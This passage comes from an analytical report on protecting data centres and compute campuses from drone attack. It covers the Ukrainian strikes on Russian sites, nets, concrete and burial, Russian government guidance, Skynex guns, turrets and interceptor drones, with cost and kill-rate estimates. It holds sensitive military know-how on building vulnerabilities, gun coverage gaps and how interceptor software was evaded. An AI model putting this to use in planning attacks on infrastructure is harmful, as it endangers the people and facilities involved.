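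The companies had little help from the state. Russia's finance ministry refused to let large businesses deduct the cost of drone defence from their taxes, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

By a rough calculation, better weapons would stop far more drones. Suppose that 20 drones reach a site. If gunners get one chance at each and succeed one time in ten, 18 get through. If the site's weapons have the 68% kill chance assumed earlier and time for three shots at each drone, fewer than one gets through on average, and the chance that none does is about 51%. With 100 drones, as before, about three would still get through. Meduza may therefore be right that even a strong point defence would fail against the largest raids, but the gunfire at Yandex is not enough evidence to tell. In the Gulf, a second layer looked promising because a national defence had already stopped most of the drones,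 and the Russian sites outside Moscow lacked that protection.

Photographs from Balakovo suggest that the drones damaged Sberbank's unfinished data centre, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center*. Sberbank had obtained permission to repel drones itself, an unusual right for a Russian company. *Atacuri cu drone în Rusia* (Teodoreanu, 2026) reports that some Russian commentators thought Sberbank had guarded its site better than Yandex because its services kept working, but an unfinished data centre has few services to lose.

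### Why the damage was so large

HAKA Moscow, which built one of Yandex's Vladimir data centres in 2016 and 2017, said its main aims were to build quickly, allow for expansion and reduce the need for active cooling, according to Digi24. It used a light metal structure instead of the reinforced concrete slabs common in Soviet industrial buildings. Such a structure keeps out the weather but is vulnerable to a drone with a relatively small warhead.

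Ukrainian drones have also badly damaged other metal-framed buildings. In 2025 they practically destroyed the building and equipment of Russia's only major optical fibre factory, which a Finnish company built in Saransk in the late 2000s. Russian officials expected repairs to take several years. Soviet-era power stations have proved much harder to damage with drones.

Fire then spreads the damage beyond the point of impact. Jauns.lv's *Datu centram "VKontakte" netālu no Sanktpēterburgas nodarīti kritiski postījumi* (2026) describes what probably happened at the VK site. Data centres often put out fires by filling a room with gas, which works only if the room is sealed, so a hole in the roof makes the system useless. Soot also blocks the servers' vents and leaves a conductive film on their circuit boards, which can cause short circuits when someone turns the equipment back on. The account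 rests largely on a satellite image, so its description of the damage inside the building is an informed guess, though a plausible one.

Yandex's energy-saving approach to cooling may have spread the soot further. A data centre that needs little active cooling usually draws in large volumes of outside air and moves it through the halls. If the fans keep running during a fire, the air can carry smoke to equipment far from the flames. An operator can limit this by quickly shutting the dampers and stopping the fans, but then the servers have to stop too.

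Chustuzian estimates that it takes two to six months to replace power and cooling equipment and about a year and a half to put up a new building. He says a modern 20 MW data centre costs about 12 billion roubles ($140 million) without servers, and that the servers cost more than the building and its plant.

### Nets and cages

A net or cage is meant to stop a drone, or set off its warhead, some metres short of the building. The blast weakens quickly with distance, but fragments can still damage whatever is behind the net.

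The light nets that armies hang at the front were designed for small drones, and Digi24 reports that they do not work against aircraft-type drones with warheads of tens of kilograms. A 3 kg quadcopter flying at 100 km/h has a kinetic energy of about 1.2 kilojoules. A 200 kg Shahed at 180 km/h has 250 kilojoules, about 200 times as much, and a jet-powered drone of the same weight at 500 km/h has about 1,900.

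Russia's oil companies have been trying heavier versions for more than two years. Bashneft began putting metal nets around its main refining units in spring 2024, but drones still put its refineries out of action in 2026. Other companies were building metal cages around refineries by autumn 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2025).

A leaked presentation from the oil company Rosneft is the best evidence of what the builders expected of their barriers. According to Euromaidan Press' *Rosneft's classified document recommended smoke screens against GPS-guided drones* (2026), it proposed eight barriers made from available materials, including steel cable nets, scaffolding, shipping containers and concrete panels, and Rosneft's engineers listed the faults of each. They noted that fragments could pass through the cable nets around storage tanks and that the company did not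 have enough scaffolding to cover its sites. Defence24's *How the Russians protect refineries against drones?* reports that Rosneft admits such measures cannot provide complete protection. In February 2026 drones set fire to an oil depot in western Russia that had nets over it.

This record probably makes nets look worse than they are, because a burning refinery is visible from space while a drone that blows up in a cage leaves little to photograph. Companies have also only recently begun installing stronger designs. Digi24 found no data yet on how well these work, and the sturdier cages under construction in the Gulf had not been attacked by drones either, because Iran had recently switched from drones to missiles for attacks on land targets. Repeated hits in the same place can break through even a strong cage.

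For a data centre, nets are easiest to justify over small, vital outdoor equipment, such as transformers and cooling units, where stopping even some of the fragments might save months of repairs. Cooling units need mesh rather than a solid roof so that their heat can escape.

### Concrete and burial

The case for concrete rests mainly on how attackers choose their weapons and targets. Russia prefers to use ballistic and cruise missiles against reinforced concrete buildings in Ukraine, because they carry hundreds of kilograms of explosive and hit with much more energy than a drone. Ukraine has few long-range missiles and prefers lighter targets, such as refineries, warehouses and now data centres, according to Digi24. A concrete data centre might therefore force an enemy to use a scarce cruise missile instead of a cheap drone, which would improve the cost-exchange ratio without the defender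 firing a shot. Concrete also works in fog and needs no crew or ammunition.

No drone seems to have hit a concrete data centre. ComNews points to one in Belarus that opened in 2016, with outer walls of aerated concrete blocks 400 mm thick and a roof on reinforced concrete slabs at least as thick. The ComNews editor compared the building to a bunker. The comparison fits the roof better than the walls, because aerated concrete is full of air bubbles and much weaker than reinforced concrete. Thick walls also don't protect the transformers and cooling units outside.

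Burying the whole site would protect more of it but cost much more. The bunker developer whose $200 million estimate Jones reported estimates that building underground in America costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary data centre, and Jones adds that burial complicates maintenance and expansion. Sberbank designed the technical halls at Balakovo to cover 62,400 square metres. Building that area underground at $2,000 per square foot would cost about $1.3 billion, almost as much as the $1.4 billion Sberbank planned to spend on the whole project. Construction is probably cheaper in Russia, but burial could still add hundreds of millions of dollars.

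Even an underground data centre has to release its heat, and Russian specialists say it is unclear how to protect its heat outlets or communication links, Kommersant reported. Anton Averyanov, head of the IT company ST IT, told the newspaper that burial would probably stop light drones but that heavier warheads could break through the soil.

Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. It also relies heavily on hosting abroad, so it can move services to another country when Russia destroys a building (Tom's Hardware, *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*). Russian companies can less easily do this because the law requires them to keep much of their data in Russia.

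### The Russian government's recommendations

By the end of October the digital ministry had approved recommendations for protecting data centres from drones. Kommersant reported that they apply to planned, unfinished and existing sites, whoever owns them, and divide critical sites into three categories by the consequences of their failure.

| Category | Effect of losing the site | Recommended building |
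|---|---|---|
| K1, strategic | Disrupts key functions of the state for an hour or more | Underground, in rock or in a bunker |
| K2, regional or sectoral | Disrupts economically or socially important systems for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3, corporate | Serious losses for individual organisations only | Ordinary building above ground |

The ministry recommends that every site protect its cooling and power systems, as well as its server halls, from blast and fragments. It also recommends electronic warfare, weapons against aerial threats, backup copies of critical services, and making existing sites harder to see from the air. It advises operators to coordinate with the military and emergency services through a shared control centre. Some operators had started fitting nets before the recommendations came out, according to The Insider.

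The ministry's priorities make sense for the state but are less useful to the owner of an AI cluster. Yandex's supercomputers were very expensive and hard to replace, but losing them for an hour would hardly have disrupted the government. Judged by the effects of an outage, a site full of AI chips could fall into the lowest category and be housed in an ordinary building.

People in the industry expect the measures to raise the price of data centre services by about 10%. According to Sia.ru, Chustuzian estimates that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5–10% to the cost of a site, which he compares with losing 87% of its value and months of work. For Balakovo, 5–10% of the planned investment would be about $70–140 million. Others gave a minimum of a few million dollars for protecting a large data centre, so the two estimates evidently cover different things. Neither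 would cover the cost of burying a site, and the cheaper items on Chustuzian's list are the nets, which have performed poorly at refineries.

His figures imply that perfect protection would pay for itself if the chance of a destructive strike over the life of the site were above about 6–12%. If the protection prevented only half the damage, the threshold would be about 12–23%. Ukraine hit five of Russia's roughly 250 data centres, or 2%, in eleven nights, and large ones are more likely targets. The threshold no longer looks high for the owner of a large site in European Russia, provided that the protection can stop at least half of what reaches the site.

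## Guns: Skynex and automated turrets

Gun defences range from a soldier aiming a machine gun by eye to a battery of radar-directed cannon that costs about €70 million. Both use ammunition that is cheap compared with missiles, but they differ greatly in range and accuracy, so the gunfire in the videos from Yandex's data centres is a poor guide to what guns can do against drones.

### Aiming at a moving drone

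A drone keeps moving while the shell is in the air, so the gun has to aim at where the drone will be when the shell arrives. A radar, or a camera paired with a laser range finder, measures the drone's position repeatedly to find its speed and course. A computer estimates the shell's flight time, moves the aim point forward by the distance the drone will cover in that time, and recalculates the flight time to the new point. After a few repetitions the aim point barely changes, and the gun can fire.

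Rheinmetall's 35 mm shell takes 2.33 seconds to fly 2 km, according to the German arms maker's brochure *Oerlikon Ahead Air Burst Ammunition*. A Shahed at 180 km/h covers 117 metres in that time, and a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h covers 324 metres. If the computer's estimate of the drone's speed is off by 2%, the aim point is wrong by 2.3 metres for the Shahed and 6.5 metres for the jet.

Even a perfectly aimed gun scatters its shots, because the barrel vibrates and no two rounds are identical. If the rounds spread evenly over a circle 4 metres across at 2 km, and the drone has a frontal area of half a square metre, each round has a 4% chance of hitting. The gun then needs about 25 rounds on average for one hit, and a single hole in a wing may not bring the drone down.

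### Shells that burst in front of the target

Rheinmetall's AHEAD round bursts just short of the drone and fills the space in front of it with tungsten pellets. The standard version carries 152 pellets weighing about 500 grams in total. A charge of less than a gram opens the shell, so the pellets do their damage through speed alone.

| Distance beyond the burst | Width of the pellet cloud | Pellets per square metre |
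|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.8 m | 61 |
| 20 m | 3.5 m | 15 |
| 30 m | 5.3 m | 7 |
| 40 m | 7.1 m | 4 |

Seven or eight pellets would hit a drone with half a square metre facing the burst if the shell burst 20 metres away, and about two would hit at 40 metres. Each pellet weighs 3.3 grams and at 20 metres still has about 900 joules, roughly twice the energy of a 9 mm pistol bullet. Bursting the shell earlier spreads the pellets wider, which allows for more aiming error, but fewer of them hit.

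Each shell has to burst at the right moment, because at a range of 2 km a 1% error in its speed would move the burst by about 20 metres, enough to put it behind the drone. Coils at the muzzle therefore measure each shell's speed, and another coil sets its fuze to match.

Rheinmetall also makes a shell with more than 600 smaller pellets for small, agile drones. In a company demonstration that Janes reported, a gun fired 18 of these rounds at a swarm of eight small drones 800–900 metres away. The 152-pellet shell, which Ukraine uses, probably suits a 200 kg Shahed better because its pellets are heavier.

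### Skynex: equipment and price

Rheinmetall sells Skynex, a gun system built around this ammunition. A battery normally has up to four unmanned guns, a search radar and a command post in a shipping container. Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Skynex Air Defence System* lists each gun with a range of 4 km, a rate of fire of 1,000 rounds a minute and 252 rounds ready to fire. The search radar has a range of 35 or 50 km, depending on its mode. The command post assigns each drone to a gun, which follows it with its own tracking radar, cameras and laser range finder.

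Four people run the battery from the command post. Filling those four seats around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes about 20 people, allowing for leave.

Rheinmetall's *Breakthrough in air defence* (2025) gives the clearest price, from an Italian order. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Skynex Shoots Down 12 Air Targets in a Single Engagement* gives the price of Ukraine's first two systems, and Adevărul's *Ucrainenii critică sistemele antidronă Rheinmetall comandate și de România* gives Romania's price before tax.

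| Buyer | Systems | Total price | Price per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, first delivery | 2 | €182 million | €91 million |
| Italy, first order | 1 | €73 million | €73 million |
| Italy, option | 3 | €204 million | €68 million |
| Romania | 7 | €476 million | €68 million |

The differences probably reflect how much ammunition, training and spares each contract includes. Romania is spending another €450 million on 35 mm ammunition for Skynex and its other guns.

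### Skynex: cost per kill

Turko (2025), in *How many smart-fused rounds does Skynex need to down Shahed*, describes a Ukrainian video in which the first shell destroyed a Shahed drone, though the gun typically fires about ten. Calibre Defence's *Balancing the books* also estimates up to ten rounds for a drone of this size, at no more than about $1,000 each, so a burst would cost up to about $10,000.

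RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian forces reveal key advantages of Skynex air defense system* (2026) gives a lower figure of about €4,000 per target, compared with €300,000–500,000 for a German IRIS-T missile. That would require shorter bursts or cheaper shells, and the only contract with a published quantity is consistent with either. According to ASDNews (2024), a European country ordered a six-digit number of AHEAD rounds for a sum in the low hundreds of millions of euros. If it spent €100 million, each round cost €1,000 if it bought 100,000 and €333 if it bought 300,000.

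Even if a burst costs $10,000 and half the bursts miss, each kill takes $20,000 of ammunition, well below the $50,000 price of a Shahed. But most of the cost is the battery itself, at €70–90 million. By June 2026 one Ukrainian Skynex battery had shot down two cruise missiles and about 35 Shaheds, according to Militarnyi, so the equipment alone has cost roughly €2 million or more per target so far. That figure will fall as the battery shoots down more, but a campus in a country at peace might see one raid in ten years, or none.

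### How Skynex has performed

The same battery of four guns destroyed 12 of those targets in a single engagement: one cruise missile and 11 Shaheds. Militarnyi does not report how many others flew past or how quickly the 12 arrived.

An internal Ukrainian report obtained by the German magazine *Stern* is less favourable. According to Romanchenko's summary in *Skynex in Ukraine*, two batteries with eight guns were defending an industrial site in western Ukraine on 1 April 2026. Their operators had placed the guns so that at least two could fire at any target. The radars detected two drones about 20 km away. One drone flew through the zone where the guns should have been certain to engage it, but they fired only one shot, which missed, and the drone hit the site.

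Three of the eight guns broke down within minutes, with faults in the hydraulics, the tracking radar and the loading mechanism. Only two could follow the target reliably. Watson's *L'Ukraine juge ce canon développé en Suisse «extrêmement peu fiable»* reports that two people involved confirmed the incident to Stern independently of each other. Rheinmetall would not discuss the incident but said that Skynex had proved exceptionally effective in Ukraine. A German official told Stern that operators might have made mistakes and that too few systems were in use to judge them by one incident.

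The official's caution is fair, but the case matters for data centres because the set-up was so similar to what a campus owner might buy. One of two drones got past equipment worth well over €130 million. At 180 km/h the drones would have needed more than six minutes to cover the 20 km, so the crews had plenty of warning. The guns were unreliable, and formulas based on range and rate of fire don't account for that. If only half the guns work during an attack, the owner has to buy twice as many.

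### The Gepard

Ukraine has also relied on the Gepard, a German armoured vehicle from the 1970s with two 35 mm cannon and its own radar. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1243* calls it one of the country's best defences against Shaheds. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 with Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* describes it as highly effective, especially when other sensors direct its crew to the target.

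These judgements rest more on reputation than on numbers. UNITED24 Media acknowledges that Ukraine rarely publishes how many drones each type of weapon shoots down, so outsiders cannot calculate the Gepard's kill probability or compare it with that of Skynex.

The Gepard's advantage is cheaper ammunition. A September 2025 article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC puts Gepard shells at about $600 each and AHEAD rounds at over $1,000. It also reported that the 300,000 shells supplied to Ukraine were running low. The Gepard is mobile, so its crew can move to wherever drones are heading, but this matters much less to the owner of a fixed site than to an army.

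### Machine-gun teams and automated turrets

Mobile fire teams are the cheapest form of gun defence. They drive machine guns, shoulder-fired missiles and jamming equipment to positions under the drones' expected path, and reduce the number that reach cities. A heavy machine gun such as the American M2 Browning has an effective range of about 1.5 km against aircraft, according to CUAS Hub.

Most of the cost is staff. Keeping a three-person team at one position around the clock takes about 15 people. A campus with 16 positions would need about 240, far more than many data centres employ.

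Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret designed to need far fewer people. It carries an M2 machine gun, and its software tracks the drone, calculates how far ahead of it to aim, and fires. The developers told UNITED24 Media that a crew only has to position the turret and supply it with radar data, Kyiv Post reported. The site therefore needs a radar as well, and someone still has to load, clean and repair the guns.

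The hardest part of the design was mechanical. ITC.ua reports that the engineers had to remove all free play from the turret's moving parts while ensuring it could withstand the recoil. At 1.5 km, play of one-thousandth of a radian, about a seventeenth of a degree, moves the bullet by 1.5 metres.

The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) gives the cost of a turret as about $150,000 and recommends that the army adopt similar weapons. The paper also notes the turret's short range and its vulnerability to bad weather, which is hard to avoid in a weapon aimed by camera. DroneXL (2025), citing an officer who spoke to Business Insider, reported that the turret had shot down at least six drones. Without a count of the drones it missed, the turret's success rate is unknown.

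The developers say the turret can hit targets flying at up to 800 km/h, according to UNITED24 Media. A drone at that speed would cross the gun's range in less than seven seconds, so the turret would have to find it, aim and hit a vital part almost immediately.

### How many guns a campus needs

The number of drones a gun can engage is its range divided by the drones' speed and then by the time needed per target, so a cannon's extra range increases its capacity proportionally. The table assumes 10 seconds per target, a drone flying straight at the gun, and a kill with every burst.

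| Drone speed | Within reach of a 4 km cannon | Drones one cannon can stop | Within reach of a 1.5 km machine gun | Drones one machine gun can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 80 s | 8 | 30 s | 3 |
| 500 km/h | 29 s | 2 | 11 s | 1 |
| 600 km/h | 24 s | 2 | 9 s | 0 |

A Skynex gun holds enough shells for 25 ten-round bursts, so when drones arrive together, it runs out of time to shoot long before it runs out of ammunition. It could stop about eight slow drones, or about four if half its bursts missed.

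On a large campus, many of the guns will be too far from an attack to fire at it. For example, a square site 5 km on a side, about the size of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, might have one gun of a Skynex battery at each corner. The battery covers the whole fence, but only the two nearest guns can reach a drone heading for the middle of one side. The other two are at least 5 km from that side and cannot reach the fence there. The near guns can fire at the drone over its last 3.1 km, which takes 62 seconds at 180 km/h. Each has time to stop six drones at that speed, so the battery stops about 12. It stops four if the drones fly at 500 km/h.

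The next table shows how many batteries the site would need if all the drones came from one side at once, and what they would cost at €68 million each.

| Drones in the raid | Batteries needed at 180 km/h | Cost | Batteries needed at 500 km/h | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | €340 million | 13 | €884 million |
| 100 | 9 | €612 million | 25 | €1.7 billion |

An owner could probably pay less than this. Rheinmetall says buyers can add guns to an existing system, so a site with 20 guns might not need five radars and five command posts. A site that expects attack from only one direction could put all its guns on that side and need roughly half as many. But the table assumes that every gun works and every burst destroys its target, and the Stern report gives reason to doubt both.

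Drones arriving further apart would help the defender much more than cheaper shells would. If 100 slow drones came in groups of 12, a minute or two apart, a single battery could in principle stop them all. But the two guns facing them would run out of shells after 50 bursts, so the crew would have to reload under attack.

In theory, machine-gun turrets look far cheaper than Skynex. Sixteen of them, spaced 1.25 km apart around the fence, would cost $2.4 million. At the weakest point, halfway between two turrets, both can reach a drone for its last 1.4 km, or 27 seconds at 180 km/h. Each turret has time to stop two drones at that speed, so the ring stops four. To stop 50 at one point, the owner would need 13 such rings, or 208 turrets, for about $31 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of five Skynex batteries. A ring would stop no drones flying at 500 km/h, which cross the 1.4 km in just under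 10 seconds.

The comparison depends on the turrets' chance of destroying a drone, which nobody has published. If they succeeded one time in ten, the site would need ten times as many turrets, which would cost over $300 million, about the same as Skynex. The developers' estimate of 10 to 30 turrets for a large city also looks optimistic, given that 16 barely surround one campus. An estimate of 10 to 30 makes more sense for covering a few important buildings. At a data centre, the turrets would suit a substation or a cooling plant better than the whole perimeter.

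### Height, obstacles and falling debris

Some Russian drones fly as high as 5 km, out of reach of both Gepards and mobile fire teams, according to UNITED24 Media. A drone aimed at a campus has to descend eventually, so guns at the site can still fire at it, but only late and briefly. Height also reduces a machine gun's horizontal range, from 1.5 km to 1.1 km against a drone 1,000 metres up.

Ground radars detect very low-flying drones late. An airborne radar, such as the one Sweden supplied to Ukraine, can detect them from farther away, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. At a data centre campus, buildings also block the view. A gun 3 metres above the ground and 200 metres behind a 20-metre-high data hall has no line of sight to a drone flying at 100 metres until it is about 1.1 km away. A slow drone covers that distance in 23 seconds,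 so a gun that nominally has 80 seconds to engage it loses almost three-quarters of that time. Guns on roofs or towers avoid this, but the structure has to withstand the recoil.

Guns can endanger people near the site they defend. AHEAD shells destroy themselves if they miss, but a ten-round burst still scatters about 1,500 pellets. Ordinary heavy machine-gun bullets do not self-destruct and can travel more than 6 km. A gunner aiming at a drone 1.5 km away and 100 metres up holds the barrel only about five degrees above the horizontal, so bullets that miss may land on neighbouring properties. A site near homes would probably have to prevent its guns from firing in some directions, which would leave gaps in the coverage.

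A drone that is shot down also falls to the ground, often with its warhead intact. After a raid of 172 drones on 2 April 2026, the Ukrainian air force reported that it had shot down or suppressed 147 and that wreckage had fallen at eight sites, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine downs 147 of 172 drones, 22 UAVs hit 12 locations* (2026). Guns on a campus fence with a range of 3 or 4 km would bring drones down on whatever lies within that distance.

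### Ammunition and delivery times

For one site, the cost of ammunition is small. Firing two ten-round bursts at each drone in a raid of 100 would use 2,000 AHEAD rounds, worth about $2 million. Getting the rounds may be harder than paying for them. GAU's *Additional Skynex air defence for Ukraine?* (2026), from a project that tracks German military aid, reports on a video suggesting that Ukraine has received another Skynex unit but may be short of ammunition for it.

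Rheinmetall had delivered more than 600,000 AHEAD rounds to all its customers by the time of its 2024 brochure. At ten rounds per kill, that is enough to shoot down 60,000 drones. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025 alone, according to Just Security. Ukraine needs 800,000 rounds of 20 mm ammunition for F-16 fighters to shoot at jet-powered drones for half a year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Needs 800,000 Rounds for F-16s to Combat Russian Shahed Drones* (2026). Gun barrels also wear out, though only slowly when fired in short bursts.

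The wait for the guns may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Italy received its first Skynex in December 2025, 11 months after ordering it, according to Rheinmetall's *Cutting-edge drone defence technology* (2025). Later customers have to wait longer. Rheinmetall's *Contract worth several hundred million euros* (2026) describes an order for four systems, with the first due after 21 months and the others at six-month intervals. On that schedule, an owner who ordered five systems in December 2026 would receive the first in about September 2028 and the fifth in about September 2030.

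## Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine never had enough cannon or missiles to stop the Shaheds, so in 2025 it began sending up small drones to collide with them. By February 2026 these interceptor drones accounted for most of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv. The interceptors cost a few thousand dollars each and reach much farther than a cannon, but they need a radar to find the target and, usually, a pilot to fly them to it.

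### How an interception runs

An interceptor crew starts with a cue, which is the position, height and course of a drone detected by other sensors. Ukraine's battlefield management software merges feeds from the country's sensor network to put a pilot in the right place at the right time, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET.

The crew then launches the interceptor. P1-Sun, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, takes off vertically and tips forward 90 degrees to fly with its bullet-shaped nose first, according to DroneXL (2026), which summarises a report in The Economist. It flies at about 350 km/h. Sting, from another Ukrainian company, Wild Hornets, is a four-rotor drone that does a similar job. A commander in the National Guard's Lazar's Group, identified only as Phoenix, told C4ISRNET that a good radar shows the pilot both the target and the interceptor, so the pilot can steer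 the interceptor to the target.

At close range the pilot switches to the interceptor's camera, usually a thermal one at night, and either rams the drone or sets off a charge beside it. A pilot who approaches from behind has more time to aim. A Sting flying at 300 km/h takes 30 seconds to close the last kilometre to a Shahed flying at 180 km/h from behind, but less than eight seconds head-on. Russia has fitted some drones with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pilots chasing them, and a few with air-to-air missiles.

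P1-Sun carries a small charge in its tip, though pilots say the impact alone often brings the Shahed down. Heiner Philipp, an engineer who works with a group supplying Ukraine, told CEPA, an American think tank, that an interceptor probably needs at least 1 kg of explosive to set off the Shahed's warhead in the air. Otherwise the warhead may reach the ground intact.

Some interceptors finish the attack themselves. A pilot flies Merops, made by a company that former Google head Eric Schmidt founded, to within sight of the target, and then its software takes over. DroneXL puts its hit rate in Ukraine at 95%, but Russian crews noticed that it attacked from below and began flying their Shaheds lower. Later they programmed them to make random turns every few minutes to confuse the software.

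It is unclear how common such automation is. Phoenix said in March that his pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes failed. In May, Andrii Hrytseniuk, who then headed the government's defence technology incubator Brave1, said that crews mostly let the software proceed while a person watches and can cancel (Altman, 2026, *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*). Phoenix was describing one unit, and Hrytseniuk's job was to promote the industry.

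Sting has a range of about 25 km, and the latest version has a top speed of 315 km/h, up from 280, according to iDNES.cz's *Ukrajinci ukázali, jak sestřelují Rusům nové tryskové šáhedy*. The article also reports that it can climb above 7 km, but a photo caption in Altman's article gives 3 km, which may be closer to what crews achieve in practice. A Sting costs $2,000 to $2,500. A P1-Sun costs $1,000 to $3,000, according to Siegel's *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations & Cost Efficiencies* (2026).

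### The record

Most of the numbers come from officials and manufacturers, who count different things. In the table below, the January figure comes from DroneXL, and the February figures come from C4ISRNET and *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). The P1-Sun totals come from *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (Levytska, 2026) and *Ukraine's latest interceptor drone is already chasing Russia's fastest Shahed drones* (Udinmwen, 2026). The last two rows come from *Wild Hornets' Sting S hits jet-powered Gerans as company plans mass production* (NV, 2026) and *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (Militarnyi, 2026).

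| Period in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% of 1,704 | Shaheds destroyed | The Economist |
| February | 30% | All drones destroyed in Ukraine | Air force |
| February | Over 70% | Shaheds shot down around Kyiv | Commander-in-chief |
| 1 January to 23 April | Over 3,000 | Shahed-type drones destroyed by P1-Sun | Defence ministry adviser |
| To late July | Over 5,500 | Drones destroyed by P1-Sun since it entered service | Press report |
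| To early October | About 14,000 | Shaheds and Gerbera decoys destroyed by Wild Hornets' drones since they entered service | Manufacturer |
| Late October to late November | 1,200 | Shaheds destroyed by the Bullet interceptor | Manufacturer |

The two February percentages are compatible because the 30% includes reconnaissance drones and decoys nationwide, while the 70% covers only Shaheds around the capital. CEPA quotes a much larger figure from the defence minister, 33,000 drones in March, but it includes small drones over the front line and is not a good measure of defence against Shaheds. Hrytseniuk said that by May interceptors were destroying most Shaheds nationwide, but he would not give a number.

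DroneXL credited P1-Sun with shooting down just over 700 Shaheds by late February. If both counts are right, it made about three-quarters of its 3,000 kills in the next eight weeks. General Cherry, which makes Bullet, told Militarnyi that Bullet's share among interceptors built to stop Shaheds rose from 15% in September to 37% in November. A data centre owner who stocked up on one model could find within months that crews preferred another.

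The success rate is harder to establish. President Zelensky has given an average of 68%, according to UNITED24 Media, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a rate "exceeding 60%", but neither figure has a published definition. The commander-in-chief said that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, according to C4ISRNET, which works out to a success rate of about 24% per sortie.

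The 68% and 24% rates could both be right if the 68% counts only interceptors that reached a target. Dividing 1,500 kills by 0.68 gives about 2,200 attacks, which would mean that roughly two in three launches never found a target. If a defender launches three interceptors at each of 100 drones, about three drones get through if each interceptor has a 68% chance of a kill, compared with about 44 if it has a 24% chance.

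### What a kill costs

Ukraine's interceptors cost up to $3,000 on average, according to defence ministry adviser Hanna Hvozdiar, quoted by Levytska. UNITED24 Media puts the cost at $3,000 to $5,000. The cost per kill depends heavily on which success rate is right.

| Price of one interceptor | Cost per kill at 68% | Cost per kill at 24% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $3,700 | $10,500 |
| $3,000 | $4,400 | $12,600 |
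| $5,000 | $7,400 | $21,000 |

Even the highest of these is less than half the price of a $50,000 Shahed. The 24% column may also be too pessimistic, since a crew that finds nothing can sometimes land the interceptor and use it again. But a decoy costs only a few thousand dollars, and C4ISRNET reports that decoys make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. A defender who spends $12,600 to destroy a $3,000 decoy spends about four times what the decoy cost.

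Radars, communications, training and round-the-clock duty add to the price of the interceptors. In a worked example from Delo.ua, a unit destroys 100 jet-powered drones with 200 interceptors at $10,000 each and spends another $400,000 on detection, duty and upkeep. Each kill therefore costs $24,000, or 2.4 times the price of an interceptor. These figures are assumptions that suit a unit in constant combat.

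A data centre would shoot down far fewer drones, so its equipment and staff would cost more per kill. Delo.ua puts the equipment to protect one large industrial site at $250,000 to $500,000 or more. Staffing one three-person post around the clock takes 15 people. At an assumed $50,000 a year each, they would cost $750,000 a year, as much as 250 interceptors.

### Radar, pilots and weather

The head of an industry group said in March that Ukraine was making two to three times as many interceptors as its armed forces needed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). Hrytseniuk put output at more than 2,000 a day.

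Good radars and trained crews are scarcer. Phoenix said the real obstacle was sensors: "We just need better radar." Romanenko reports that the air force's biggest problem was staffing, and that Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands its unmanned air defence, appealed for gamers and IT specialists. Trainees at one range north of Kyiv included a neurologist and a graphic designer.

Remote control eases the shortage of pilots. Wild Hornets told NV that its system lets experienced pilots work in several sectors without travelling. A pilot has brought down two Shaheds from 500 km away, according to CEPA, and Hrytseniuk says that a pilot could now do it from New York. But the method depends on a data link. When SpaceX cut off Russia's smuggled Starlink terminals in February, some Ukrainian units lost their own connections and could not intercept anything. A compute campus has an advantage here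 because it already has several fibre connections.

An air force spokesman acknowledged that fog makes interception harder, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. Sunlight can damage a thermal camera, which Philipp thinks may be one reason Russia has started attacking by day. Cold drains the batteries, and crews tire on night shifts. Fog also affects lasers and camera-aimed turrets, so if a site combined them with interceptors, all its weapons could fail at once.

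An interceptor that climbs at 25 metres a second needs two minutes to reach a drone 3 km up. In that time, a Shahed flies 6 km and a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h flies almost 17 km.

### Guarding a single site

Ukraine spreads its interceptors across the country. Some crews fly fast models from forward lines to try to reach attacking drones before they get to populated areas, while others use cheap models close to a substation or apartment block, according to C4ISRNET. Near Odesa, where Shaheds arrive over the sea, larger fixed-wing interceptors search for them for hours, and small ones guard only the last few kilometres.

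A campus would probably be limited to close-in interceptors. But attackers must come to the site, so fewer launches should end without a target, and the success rate should be closer to 68% than to 24%. Interceptors with a 25 km range could also cover a campus 5 km wide from one place, whereas a cannon battery has to spread its guns around the fence.

But the crew has little time. Suppose radar detects a drone 20 km away and the crew needs 60 seconds to identify it and launch an interceptor. The interceptor flies straight at the drone at 300 km/h. If it misses, the pilot launches a second one 30 seconds later.

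| Drone speed | Time from detection to the site | Where the first interceptor meets it | Attempts per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 400 s | 10.6 km out | 3 |
| 500 km/h | 144 s | 4.4 km out | 1 |
| 600 km/h | 120 s | 3.3 km out | 1 |

If the launchers are in the middle of a 5 km-wide campus, the third attempt to intercept a slow drone happens about 2.6 km away, only just outside the fence.

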